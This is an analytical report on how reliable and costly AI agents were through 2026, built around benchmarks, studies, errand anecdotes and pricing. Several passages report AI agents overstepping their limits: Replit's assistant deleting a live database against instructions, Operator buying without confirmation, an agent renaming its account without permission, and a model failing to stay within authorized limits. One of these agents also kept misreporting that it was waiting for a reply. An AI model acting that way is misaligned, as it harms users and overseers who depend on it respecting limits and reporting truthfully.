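Most OSWorld tasks are small. The median task can be done in six steps (clicks, text entries or keyboard commands), according to an analysis cited in Epoch AI's review of the test. A typical task is to color the background green in an image already open in an editor. Only about 12% of tasks need more than 20 steps. A person would seldom delegate a job this small on its own, so an agent could score 80% and still be of little help.

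The reviewers also found that about 15% of the tasks require only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. For example, a person would use the menus to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet with the value above them, but an agent can write a few lines of code. A rising score may therefore partly reflect better programming.

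This matters less to someone who only wants the spreadsheet filled in than to someone predicting how well an agent will handle a delivery website, where code may not help. The official results record whether an agent had a separate tool for running code, and the best agent without one, Claude Fable 5, reached 86.0% in August 2026. Agents without the tool can still open a terminal on the screen. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets although its harness included no code tool.

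Many of the instructions are ambiguous. One task asks the agent to align the first textbox on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. On some slides, several boxes form a group, so it is also unclear which one is "the first textbox". The two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair. Epoch AI accepts that a good assistant should be able to guess what a vague request means, but regards this as a different skill from using a computer.

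Epoch AI counted serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks. In one, the agent must find a rental car at Boston airport "from the 10th to the 11th", and the grading script fails any answer that doesn't set the pickup and return times to noon, which the user never mentioned. In another, the user asks to zoom out "a little bit", and the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. Epoch AI considers this error rate normal for an AI test, but it makes very high scores hard to interpret. If a tenth of the tasks are still broken, an agent that scores 90% has either solved almost everything that can be solved or benefited from some lenient scripts.

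Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. Roughly 10% of tasks depend on live websites. In one, the agent must find a cheap New York hotel, and the checking script looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign could make the task impossible. XLANG Lab has replaced some sites, routed traffic around blocks and accepted more than one correct answer, but these repairs also change the test. Epoch AI found that the lab had edited another 10% of the instructions since the July 2025 release, and warned that repairing faulty tasks can raise scores even if the agents haven't improved.

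An agent's score also depends on how many steps it may take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% with 15 steps, 58% with 50 and 63% with 100. The 72% human baseline is only a rough comparison, because it comes from students who were new to the software and did the 2024 tasks, before the repairs. A score above 72% doesn't show that an agent is better than an experienced office worker at using the programs that worker knows.

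Despite these flaws, the rise from 38% to more than 80% is at least partly real. Epoch AI itself attributed much of the progress up to its review to better computer use. But the flaws are large enough that a four-point gap, such as the one between CoAct-1 and the forecast for mid-2025, is weak evidence of whether AI 2027 was right.

### OSWorld 2.0

By the time agents passed 80%, their remaining weakness was longer tasks. Yuan and colleagues (2026) responded with *OSWorld 2.0*, a set of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original. The team hosts 31 websites itself, including copies of an email service and a bank, so the pages can't change or block the agent.

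In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in the user's email, matches them to bank charges, and copies the employee details from an earlier report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should include. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user. A second AI model plays the user and has a limited set of facts to answer from. This task resembles the household paperwork people might give a personal agent much more than coloring in a background does.

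Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on an agent for long tasks, defines two ways to turn them into a score. Binary accuracy counts a task only if the agent earns full marks, while partial accuracy averages the marks over all tasks. Suppose an agent completes the expense claim but enters the wrong total, and misses one checkpoint of 27. If the checkpoints count equally, it scores 96% on partial accuracy and zero on binary accuracy. The binary score is probably more useful to an employee waiting for the money.

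The best agent in the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%. It had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Task length was a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models compared by task length completed any that take more than 163 minutes. The agents could click and write code well enough, but they lost track of the user's conditions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check.

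Even so, 20.6% is much higher than we would expect from multiplying the success rates of short tasks. If a 1.6-hour job consisted of 48 two-minute tasks in a row, and an agent had an independent 83.5% chance of passing each one, it would finish about one job in 5,700. So agents must recover from some of their errors, or make errors that don't affect the result.

An agent can get full marks and still do damage. In a separate safety check, Yuan and colleagues describe how an agent might successfully upload a software project and thereby publish a secret access key that was in one of the files.

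Scores rose quickly after June. Claude Opus 5 ranks first on a later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, with 44.3% of tasks completed in full and a partial score of 77.7%. OpenAI has reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. That figure gives partial credit, so it is lower than Opus 5's comparable score and higher than Opus 4.8's, which is 54.8%. Comparing it with the 20.6% of tasks that Opus 4.8 completed in full would wrongly suggest that Astra completes more than three times as many.

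The number of tasks Astra completed can't be worked out from its partial score of 72.6%, because a higher partial score can go with fewer completed tasks. In the June results, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed only 13.0% of the tasks, compared with 18.2% for Opus 4.7. The same happened with Opus 5 at different effort settings. At its second-highest setting, it had a partial score of 73.1%, close to Astra's, and completed 33.3% of the tasks. At the next setting down, its partial score fell to 68.9% but it completed 36.9%.

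Testers may also run the agents differently. *LongHorizon-Harness* let its agent run commands directly on the machine and used the AI model Qwen 3.7 Plus to play the user, while Yuan and colleagues had used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for that role. A small difference between scores from different laboratories may therefore not come from the models being tested.

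## How often do agents fail at ordinary tasks, and why?

AI 2027 predicted that the agents of mid-2025 would look impressive in selected examples but be unreliable in practice. The same agent can easily be both, because an ordinary task takes many steps and one mistake can make the whole task fail.

### Small errors over many steps

If ordering dinner takes 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it has about a 36% chance of getting all 20 right (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%. Someone watching a short demonstration would hardly notice the difference in accuracy per step, but it more than doubles the number of orders completed correctly.

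An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of finishing an errand of 13 or 14 steps. At 99% accuracy the errand can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a paper on how models carry out long tasks, also concludes that gains that look negligible on a single step can let a model complete much longer tasks.

The arithmetic depends on two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. In practice errors may cluster, for example because one restaurant's website is confusing throughout. The same number of errors then falls on fewer errands, so more than 36% succeed.

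An agent that notices two burritos in the basket can remove one, so the other assumption, that every error makes the task fail, doesn't always hold. If the agent corrects half of its errors, an error rate of 5% per step falls to an effective 2.5%. The table shows the effect on a 20-step errand.

| Steps right at first | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Four in five repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
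| 95% | 36% | 60% | 82% |
| 98% | 67% | 82% | 92% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% |

An agent that makes a mistake on one step in 20 and fixes four out of five mistakes does as well as one that makes a mistake on one step in 100 and fixes none. But an agent can't fix a mistake it doesn't notice, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### Why agents miss their own mistakes

Agents notice errors best when other software reports them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error. They had more trouble when no error message prompted them, and some left out the last steps of a long job. For example, an agent ordering a delivery gets a clear signal if the site rejects an expired card, but not if it accepts the user's old address.

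Models are much worse at finding errors by themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that when a model tries to correct its reasoning without any outside check, the result does not reliably improve and can get worse. In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 got 66% of problems right at first and fixed 27% of its errors, while the strongest model got 94% right at first and fixed only 17%, presumably because its few errors were harder to spot. The strongest model still ended with about 5% of problems wrong, against 25% for GPT-3.5, because it made fewer mistakes to begin with.

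An early error that nobody catches can affect the rest of a task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong ID or a missing filter stays in an agent's working material, and the agent treats it as correct in later steps. For example, if an agent adding up a month's expenses selects the wrong month, the total will be useless, even though every later sum may be right and the spreadsheet will look consistent.

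Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced such errors through the records of 95 failed runs, most of them attempts by teams of cooperating agents to answer research questions. They had an AI model, Claude, read each record in full and find the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of the runs, something the agents saw or wrote before the failure contradicted the mistaken belief. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence.

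In one example from outside that sample, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory. It then sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for an answer, although evidence of its mistake had appeared on the screen twice.

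Wang and colleagues also found that no response in the 95 runs removed the error. But they chose only runs that had failed, so any run in which the agent caught its mistake and finished the task would not have been in the sample. Their results show how failures develop, but can't be used to calculate the repair rate missing from the table above.

The model doesn't cause every failure. In 26 of the 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter shut down the agent in charge. The harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written.

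One mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gave models the full plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. They still failed when there were many steps, and they were more likely to make a mistake if their earlier output contained some. The effect also appeared in larger models, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. That is a good reason to expect newer agents, which usually run on reasoning models, to be more reliable on long tasks.

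### Succeeding every time

A demonstration shows that an agent can do a task once. To measure how dependable the agent is, researchers run the same task several times and calculate two numbers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@3 is 99% and pass^3 is 51%. A company recording a launch video needs only one successful attempt, so pass@k is the relevant measure there. Pass^k is more relevant to a customer who uses an agent to order dinner every Friday, because the order has to go through each time.

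Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, running each task five times. One set has 165 assignments that require browsing the web and handling files. The other simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but their overall measure of reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the web and file tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run.

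The agents coped well with broken tools and unfamiliar data formats, but many were more sensitive to the wording of the request. A user who asks to "end my plan" might get a different result from one who asks to "cancel my subscription". Newer models were better at estimating how likely they were to have succeeded, which helps a user decide what to check.

Agents could have completed many more errands in 2026 than in 2024 despite these results, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measured reliability separately from success. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for one that always fails. If an agent improves from no successes in five attempts to three, its score falls from 1 to 0.04, even though customers would prefer the improved agent. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan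 had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption would be slow, and the finding favors that view. Still, it shows that higher average scores had not made agents dependable on each task.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how dependable models are on tasks of different lengths. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Someone who saw only the 50% figure might give the model an afternoon's work, but to get four successes out of five they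 would have to keep to tasks that take a skilled person under half an hour.

The gap is much wider than it would be if the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work. In that case, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, about a third of the 50% horizon, but it was less than a tenth. So length can't be the only thing that makes a task hard. The model must also have failed at some short tasks for other reasons, and a user can't identify those tasks by how long they take.

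### The agents of 2025

Agents' worst result of 2025 came on freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, in fields including game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compared their work with the professional's. An agent passed a project if a reasonable client would have accepted its work as at least equally good. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects, or about six.

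These projects are far harder than errands, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent could order a burrito. But hardly any of the work was good enough to deliver, which supports AI 2027's broader description of agents that still needed a manager.

Agents could also fail at simple decisions when a task required many of them. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Every model failed in some runs because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck repeating itself.

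Rabanser and colleagues cite two failures of products in real use. The coding assistant of Replit, a company that offers programming tools, deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Operator bought something without getting the user's confirmation. AI 2027 had predicted that assistants would check in before a purchase, and Operator had this feature, but it failed in this case. Two incidents can't show how often such failures happened, but they do show that bungled tasks could be harmful, whereas AI 2027 mentioned only funny ones.

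In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents did not yet work well enough to stand in for an employee or an intern, and that fixing their shortcomings would take about a decade. Arguably, an agent can be useful long before it is as dependable as an employee. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. They add that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a good assistant and still be unacceptable working on its own.

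That reply works better for code than for errands, so Karpathy's complaint applied more to personal agents than to coding agents. A programmer can check in a few minutes code that would have taken an hour to write, but a customer who has to check the restaurant, the dish, the address and the total has done much of the work of ordering.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's own team at AI Futures Project, similarly rates the passage about unreliable agents "broadly accurate", but notes that coding agents were possibly a little more reliable than expected. The evidence from 2025 supports this rating, though it was a safe prediction that new products would be unreliable.

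### Shopping and errands in 2026

In November 2026, Visa published the year's most relevant test, which covered 22 AI models from 12 developers on 15 shopping tasks. In one task, a simulated customer wants a new television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended, but leaves out the budget, the video formats that matter and the plan to play games on it. The model has to learn these requirements by asking, then choose a suitable product, or buy nothing if nothing fits. A run passes only if the model uncovers every requirement and makes the right decision.

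The models passed 57.2% of runs, with results ranging from 28.9% to 82.2%. Each model attempted each task three times, and it passed all three attempts in only 34.2% of cases. That figure would have been about 19% if every attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of passing, and 57.2% if models always passed the tasks they could do and always failed the others. The actual figure was between the two, so a model that bought the right television once might well choose the wrong one next time.

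Many failures came from asking too few questions. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, while the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 also guessed when they should have asked the user. Visa's models still bought something in 54% of their failed runs, and these purchases accounted for 23% of all runs. The purchases were not necessarily all bad, because a model could choose a suitable product and still fail for not asking every question.

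Visa had not yet tested checkout, payment or placing orders. A complete errand also includes those steps, and an agent can fail at any of them. But a real user can check the television before approving the purchase.

Websites and people are harder to predict outside a test. Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, lists what can go wrong: a website changes its layout, a shop runs out of stock, or an employee asks a question the agent can't answer. Better models should help with most of these problems, but they can't stop a business from refusing to deal with a machine.

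Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* describes an errand that went wrong in a way that resembles AI 2027's predictions. Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked an assistant called Faff to book a courier. It made bookings on three platforms, and the refund came late. The courier begged Sanjeed to stop the AI from calling him every minute. A plausible explanation is that the assistant lost track of what it had already done. Wang and colleagues note that agent software often keeps no record of which actions have already taken effect in the outside world, so an agent that restarts may repeat an order or payment.

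Other users had better results. In the same article, a manager at a cryptocurrency exchange describes how an agent called Instinct spotted a tax notice in his email, asked for his login details and dealt with the notice. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* describes a columnist's test of three agents. She asked OpenAI's Dots to help cancel several subscriptions but insisted on pressing the final button herself. The agent found the right pages, waited for her click and finished the job.

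Stories like these can't establish a failure rate, because people tell the funny or remarkable ones. They do show that by late 2026 an ordinary customer could give an agent a tedious errand and have it done, but that the next errand might still go badly wrong.

### The people behind the agents

Several companies dealt with unreliable agents by having people do the difficult parts. Meta added a feature to Muse that phones American businesses to book a haircut or ask whether an item is in stock. Soon after, it began a test in which human contractors secretly placed some of the calls. According to *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, a Meta vice-president told employees that some tests with human callers had reached a success rate of 95 to 98% and that the rate for AI callers was lower, but she did not say by how much.

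Part of the difference came from the people who answered the phone. Shivam says an insurance company repeatedly hung up on one employee's agent once it recognized that the caller was an AI. Meta had turned the feature on for half of its employees, and some of them objected that private information could reach call-center workers. Meta withdrew the feature for the time being and said that any public version would disclose the use of human callers. A decade earlier, it had similarly used people behind an assistant called M, and they reportedly carried out about 70% of the tasks.

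Smaller firms are more open about their agents' failures. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, relays a CNBC report that the personal-agent companies Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo increasingly pass tasks to human workers when their software can't do them reliably. Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo who runs Dazzle, described a customer who wanted a broken window repaired and a glass top for a table. The AI confused the two kinds of glass and started to work out whether the table top would fit the window. A human worker saw the mistake and took over.

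Wajo uses people for phone calls and CAPTCHAs. Its agent can also call in a person when a business has no website or blocks agents, as CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* reports. Wajo's founder, Shivani Poddar, told CBS News that such systems were "still very hybrid".

Duckbill's *The human API for AI agents* advertises that the company's workers raise an agent's completion rate from 60% to 95%. The 60% is a poor estimate of how often agents complete errands in general, because Duckbill profits if agents look unreliable without its service, and its customers presumably send it the tasks that agents find hardest.

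Because these services use human help, it is hard to tell how much of their success is due to the AI. CBS News spoke to a San Francisco customer who got $250 back after using Wajo's agent to return online purchases. Her refund doesn't show that the AI could have done the job alone. A company's published completion rate doesn't show this either unless the company also says how often a person stepped in.

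If human workers complete the errands its AI fails, customers may trust a service before the AI is reliable enough to deserve it. AI 2027 doesn't mention this arrangement, which complicates its prediction that agents would become more reliable first and people would trust them as a result. The company must pay the workers, and customers may unknowingly share private details with a stranger.

### Doing more than the user asked

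AI 2027's passage on mid-2025 describes agents that bungle their tasks. By 2026, people also complained about agents that did things nobody had asked for. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, had the same worry about personal agents. He told Cerullo in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love one to pay his bills but did not trust any on the market with his email or bank details. He said criminals might take advantage of an agent, or it might "go beyond the scope" of its instructions.

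Agents had disobeyed instructions and exceeded their permissions before. Replit's assistant deleted a database against instructions in 2025, and the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner had no permission to change user accounts. In Rabanser and colleagues' simulated airline tasks, the newest models broke the rules much less often than earlier ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

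But the agents of 2026 could also do more harm when they broke a rule. Operator left passwords and payments to the user, but a dot can sign in with stored passwords while nobody is watching. A more skilled agent is more likely to finish the errand, but also more likely to find a way around an obstacle that the user wanted it to respect. A test that checks only whether the errand was finished would count it as a success even if the agent had bypassed such an obstacle.

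## What do agents cost?

AI 2027 predicted that the better agents of mid-2025 would be expensive, with the best performance costing hundreds of dollars a month. The top plans did cost that much in 2025, and by late 2026 OpenAI was selling one for $500. But the extra money mostly bought more work from the same agent.

### What subscriptions bought

| Date | Plan | Monthly price | What it allowed |
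|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | ChatGPT Pro | $200 | Operator, which no cheaper plan included |
| Early 2025 | Devin | $500 | Cognition's coding agent |
| April 2025 | Devin, pay as you go | From $20 | The same agent, with payment by use |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Plus | $20 | 40 messages to ChatGPT agent |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Pro | $200 | 400 messages to ChatGPT agent |
| April 2026 | ChatGPT Pro 100 | $100 | 5 times the Plus allowance, temporarily 10 |
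| April 2026 | ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | 10 times the Plus allowance, temporarily 20 |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | 25 times the Plus allowance, a faster mode and one dot |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | 20 times the Plus allowance and one dot |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | Twice its September allowance |
| December 2026 | ChatGPT Plus | $20 | One dot |

OpenAI kept Operator on its $200 plan for about six months, then offered its successor, ChatGPT agent, on the $20 plan as well. BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High, Plus Users Can't Even Try* (2025) gives the limits as 400 messages a month on the $200 plan and 40 on the $20 plan. A subscriber who used the whole allowance therefore paid 50 cents a message on either plan, ignoring the plans' other features. Devin became cheap to try sooner, in the month AI 2027 came out.

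OpenAI also priced its 2026 plans in proportion to their usage limits. In April it added the $100 plan to compete with Anthropic, which had long sold one at that price, according to BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT finally offers $100/month Pro plan*. The plan cost five times as much as Plus and, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Pro $100 tier with 5X usage limits for Codex*, gave subscribers five times as much use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The $500 plan cost 25 times as much as Plus and, according to the Ukrainian news story *OpenAI запускає новий тарифний план за 500 доларів* from 24tv.ua, had 25 times the Plus limits at launch.

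OpenAI's $200 plan stayed at the same price all year, but temporary bonuses and changing limits made it hard for customers to know how much work it would buy the next month. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI employee tries to explain usage limits*, the plan had carried a double allowance since February 2026 that OpenAI never documented. The increase was due to end in May. In September the plan still gave 20 times the Plus allowance, and OpenAI announced that it would halve this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier*. A month later OpenAI cancelled the cut and doubled the allowances of the other two Pro plans.

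The $500 plan also has a faster mode, Ultrafast, which uses up the allowance eight times as quickly, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. At launch, a subscriber who left it on all the time would have had only about three times the Plus allowance.

Some differences in quality remained between plans. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), a vendor's guide, lists Astra as a chat model only on the Pro plans and plans for organisations. An individual therefore had to pay at least $100 a month to chat with OpenAI's best model.

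A dot's work did not count towards any limit in the first month after Dots launched. After that, talking to a dot would stay free but its work would count towards the plan's allowance, according to Engadget's *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you*. OpenAI also planned to sell extra dots, and more speed or more monthly work for each dot.

The claim about price was therefore right for mid-2025. The scenario's explanation, "You get what you pay for", was less accurate, because a customer with few errands could get much the same agent for $20.

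### What one errand costs

A subscriber can't tell from the monthly price what a single task costs. An agent calls the model at each step, and each call normally includes the record of everything so far, so the model processes the early steps many times. Providers reduce the cost by caching, which means storing text they have already processed and charging less when it comes up again.

The cost of a request, under OpenAI's published formula, is the sum of its new input, cached input and output, each multiplied by its price. For Astra, a million tokens cost $10 as new input, $1 as cached input and $50 as output. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 costs the same as Astra for new input and output, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking such bills. GPT-6 Sol, a smaller OpenAI model, costs a fifth as much as Astra in all three categories.

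Take the 20-step dinner order again. Suppose that the instructions take up 4,000 tokens, that each step adds 2,000 for a screenshot and a record of the last action, and that the model writes 500 tokens per step. By the last step it is reading 44,000 tokens, and over the whole order it reads 500,000. All but 44,000 of those are repeats, which the example charges at the cached price. With Astra, the order costs:

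0.044 × $10 + 0.456 × $1 + 0.010 × $50 = $1.40

| Job | Tokens read | Of which cached | Tokens written | Cost with Astra | Cost with GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 500,000 | 456,000 | 10,000 | $1.40 | $0.28 |
| 100 steps | 10,500,000 | 10,296,000 | 50,000 | $14.84 | $2.97 |

Without caching, the dinner order would cost $5.50 with Astra. OpenAI also charges slightly more for text it stores for the first time, which would add about 11 cents. The token counts are assumptions, and an agent that reasons at length or takes larger screenshots would cost more. The longer job has five times as many steps as the dinner order but costs more than ten times as much, because the history keeps growing. This is why agents are so much more expensive than chatbots. Developers can limit the growth by having the agent summarise or discard old steps, but it may then lose information it needs.

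Failures also raise the cost. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, each completed order costs an average of $1.75 ($1.40 divided by 0.8). Someone also has to deal with the incorrect dinner orders.

At list prices, $20 would buy 14 of these dinner orders with Astra, or one 100-step job. OpenAI's own costs may be well below its list prices, but the example shows why the company limits use and sells credits to people who want more. Light users presumably also help pay for heavy ones. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) argues that AI companies sell tokens at a loss to attract customers and that prices may never be this low again. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a low price can also come from cheaper computing.

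Another way to offer an agent for $20 is to run it on a cheaper model. By November, dots could also use GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). The previous version of Terra cost $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, about a fifth to a quarter of Astra's prices. Such a switch may have helped OpenAI afford to add Dots to Plus.

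### Who pays for a free agent?

Meta offers Muse free up to a usage limit and sells paid plans to heavier users. At a conference on 23 September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company expected to profit over time by "taking a small fee from transactions". International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses* says that merchants would reportedly pay this fee and that Meta was also considering taking a share of the money Muse saves its users. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta promised to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising business.

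If a restaurant paid Meta 5% of a $20 order, Meta would receive $1. That is less than the $1.40 it costs to place the order with Astra in the example, but more than the 28 cents it costs with GPT-6 Sol. Meta uses its own models, so its real costs could be quite different. Still, a fee like this can probably cover the cost of shopping if the model is cheap enough, and the fee on a television would be much larger than the fee on a burrito.

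Many errands involve no purchase, though, so an agent that sorts email or fills in a form earns no transaction fee, however many steps it takes. For some of these errands, the provider could charge a share of the user's savings. Meta said that Muse had negotiated one cable bill down by $85 a month, and a 10% share of that would be $8.50 a month.

A transaction fee also gives Meta a reason to prefer that users buy something. In some of Visa's shopping tests, the right decision was to buy nothing, and an agent that decided correctly would earn Meta no fee. A fee on the money an agent saves the user would be closer to the user's interest.

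According to Sunny in *Meta's Muse AI*, by October Zuckerberg wanted Muse to start making money sooner because of its costs. OpenAI chose advertising to help pay for its free and $8 plans, and its *Introducing ChatGPT Go* says Plus and Pro would stay ad-free.

Muse weakens AI 2027's claim about what customers have to pay. Someone other than the customer pays for Muse's computing, so it doesn't show that good agents are cheap to run. It would contradict "you get what you pay for" only if it did errands as well as paid agents do.

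### Companies that overran their budgets

Many companies pay for coding agents by the token, and in 2026 several found they had budgeted far too little. Uber encouraged its engineers to use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and ranked them by how much they used it. The share who used it rose from 32% to 84% in a few months, and by April Uber had spent its AI budget for the whole year. Au's *Does AI save costs?* puts the bill at $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month. Uber then set a monthly limit of $1,500 per employee, according to Landymore.

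These bills are 2.5 to 10 times the price of the $200 plan, OpenAI's most expensive for individuals that April. "Hundreds of dollars a month" was therefore too low for many professional users in 2026. But AI 2027 gave that figure only for mid-2025, and predicted that the most advanced systems would become more expensive.

Landymore also cites data from the payments company Ramp, in which the firms that use AI most heavily spend an average of about $7,500 per employee per month. That figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary employer spends.

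Some overruns were accidents. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, noticed that an agent had wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend, according to *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon spent $1.8 million on Claude for a failed coding project, and nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). An agent that gets stuck can keep going and add to the bill with every step, whereas a person would usually stop and ask for help.

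The largest reported figure, $500 million in one month, is also the least certain. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* relays an Axios report that a company spent that much on Claude because it had set no limits for employees. Axios did not name the company, so nobody else can confirm the sum.

Companies responded with spending limits and cheaper models, and Microsoft cancelled most of its Claude Code licences. These measures show that the bills were larger than expected, but the work may still have been worth the money. Bills could keep growing even as prices fall. Android Authority cites a Gartner forecast that running a model will cost a tenth as much in 2030 as in 2025, while token use grows by a factor of 5 to 30. Total spending would then be between half and three times its present level.

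### Was there a model ten times cheaper?

The closest match to Agent-1-mini is GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released on 29 September 2026. OpenAI says it comes close to Astra in coding and computer use at a fifth of the price. AI 2027 had predicted a tenfold saving about nine months after Agent-1, whereas OpenAI claimed a fivefold saving less than four weeks after releasing Astra.

But Agent-1 comes out in early 2026, so a model from that time is arguably a fairer starting point than Astra. GPT-5.3 costs $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's price list. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model of September 2026, costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to Yotta Labs. That makes it 17.5 times cheaper for input and 28 times cheaper for output. Luna more than meets the prediction if it does an agent's work at least as well as GPT-5.3, but prices alone can't show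 whether it does.

Luna's price fell about as far as AI 2027 predicted, and much faster. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the previous version of Luna at $1 for input and $6 for output until 30 July. Less than two months later, with the new version in September, the price had fallen by a factor of 10 for input and 12 for output. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, OpenAI says better models helped its staff find ways to lower costs. Competition may also have contributed, and the forum post describes an August price cut for GPT-5.6 Sol as promotional.

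The tenfold forecast was cautious compared with the 50-fold yearly fall that Epoch AI found in the price per token for a fixed level of capability. But newer models often use more tokens to solve the same problem, which the price per token doesn't reflect. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead examine the cost of completed work. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, the cost would fall only three- to sixfold in nine months, and the tenfold forecast for Agent-1-mini would be bold.

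Two models can differ much more in price per token than in cost per task. Astra's tokens cost about 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's after Sol's August discount. But Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, estimated that a task on its general tests cost only about 75% more with Astra, according to MindStudio, a vendor of AI software. Astra produced about 10% fewer output tokens, which explains only part of the difference. It may also have processed fewer input tokens, or Artificial Analysis may have used Sol's price from before the discount. On coding tasks, the two models cost about the same and Astra scored two points higher, according to a passage from Artificial Analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

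The same caution applies to GPT-6.1 Sol. At a fifth of Astra's price per token, it would save the customer 60% rather than 80% if it needed twice as many tokens to finish a job.

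## Do people use personal agents, and let them buy things?

AI 2027 predicted that the personal assistants of mid-2025 would "struggle to get widespread usage". That was right for 2025 and still true in autumn 2026, when outside agents placed fewer than two in every million orders at Uber. AI 2027 attributed this to unreliability, but the companies that take the orders mostly give other reasons.

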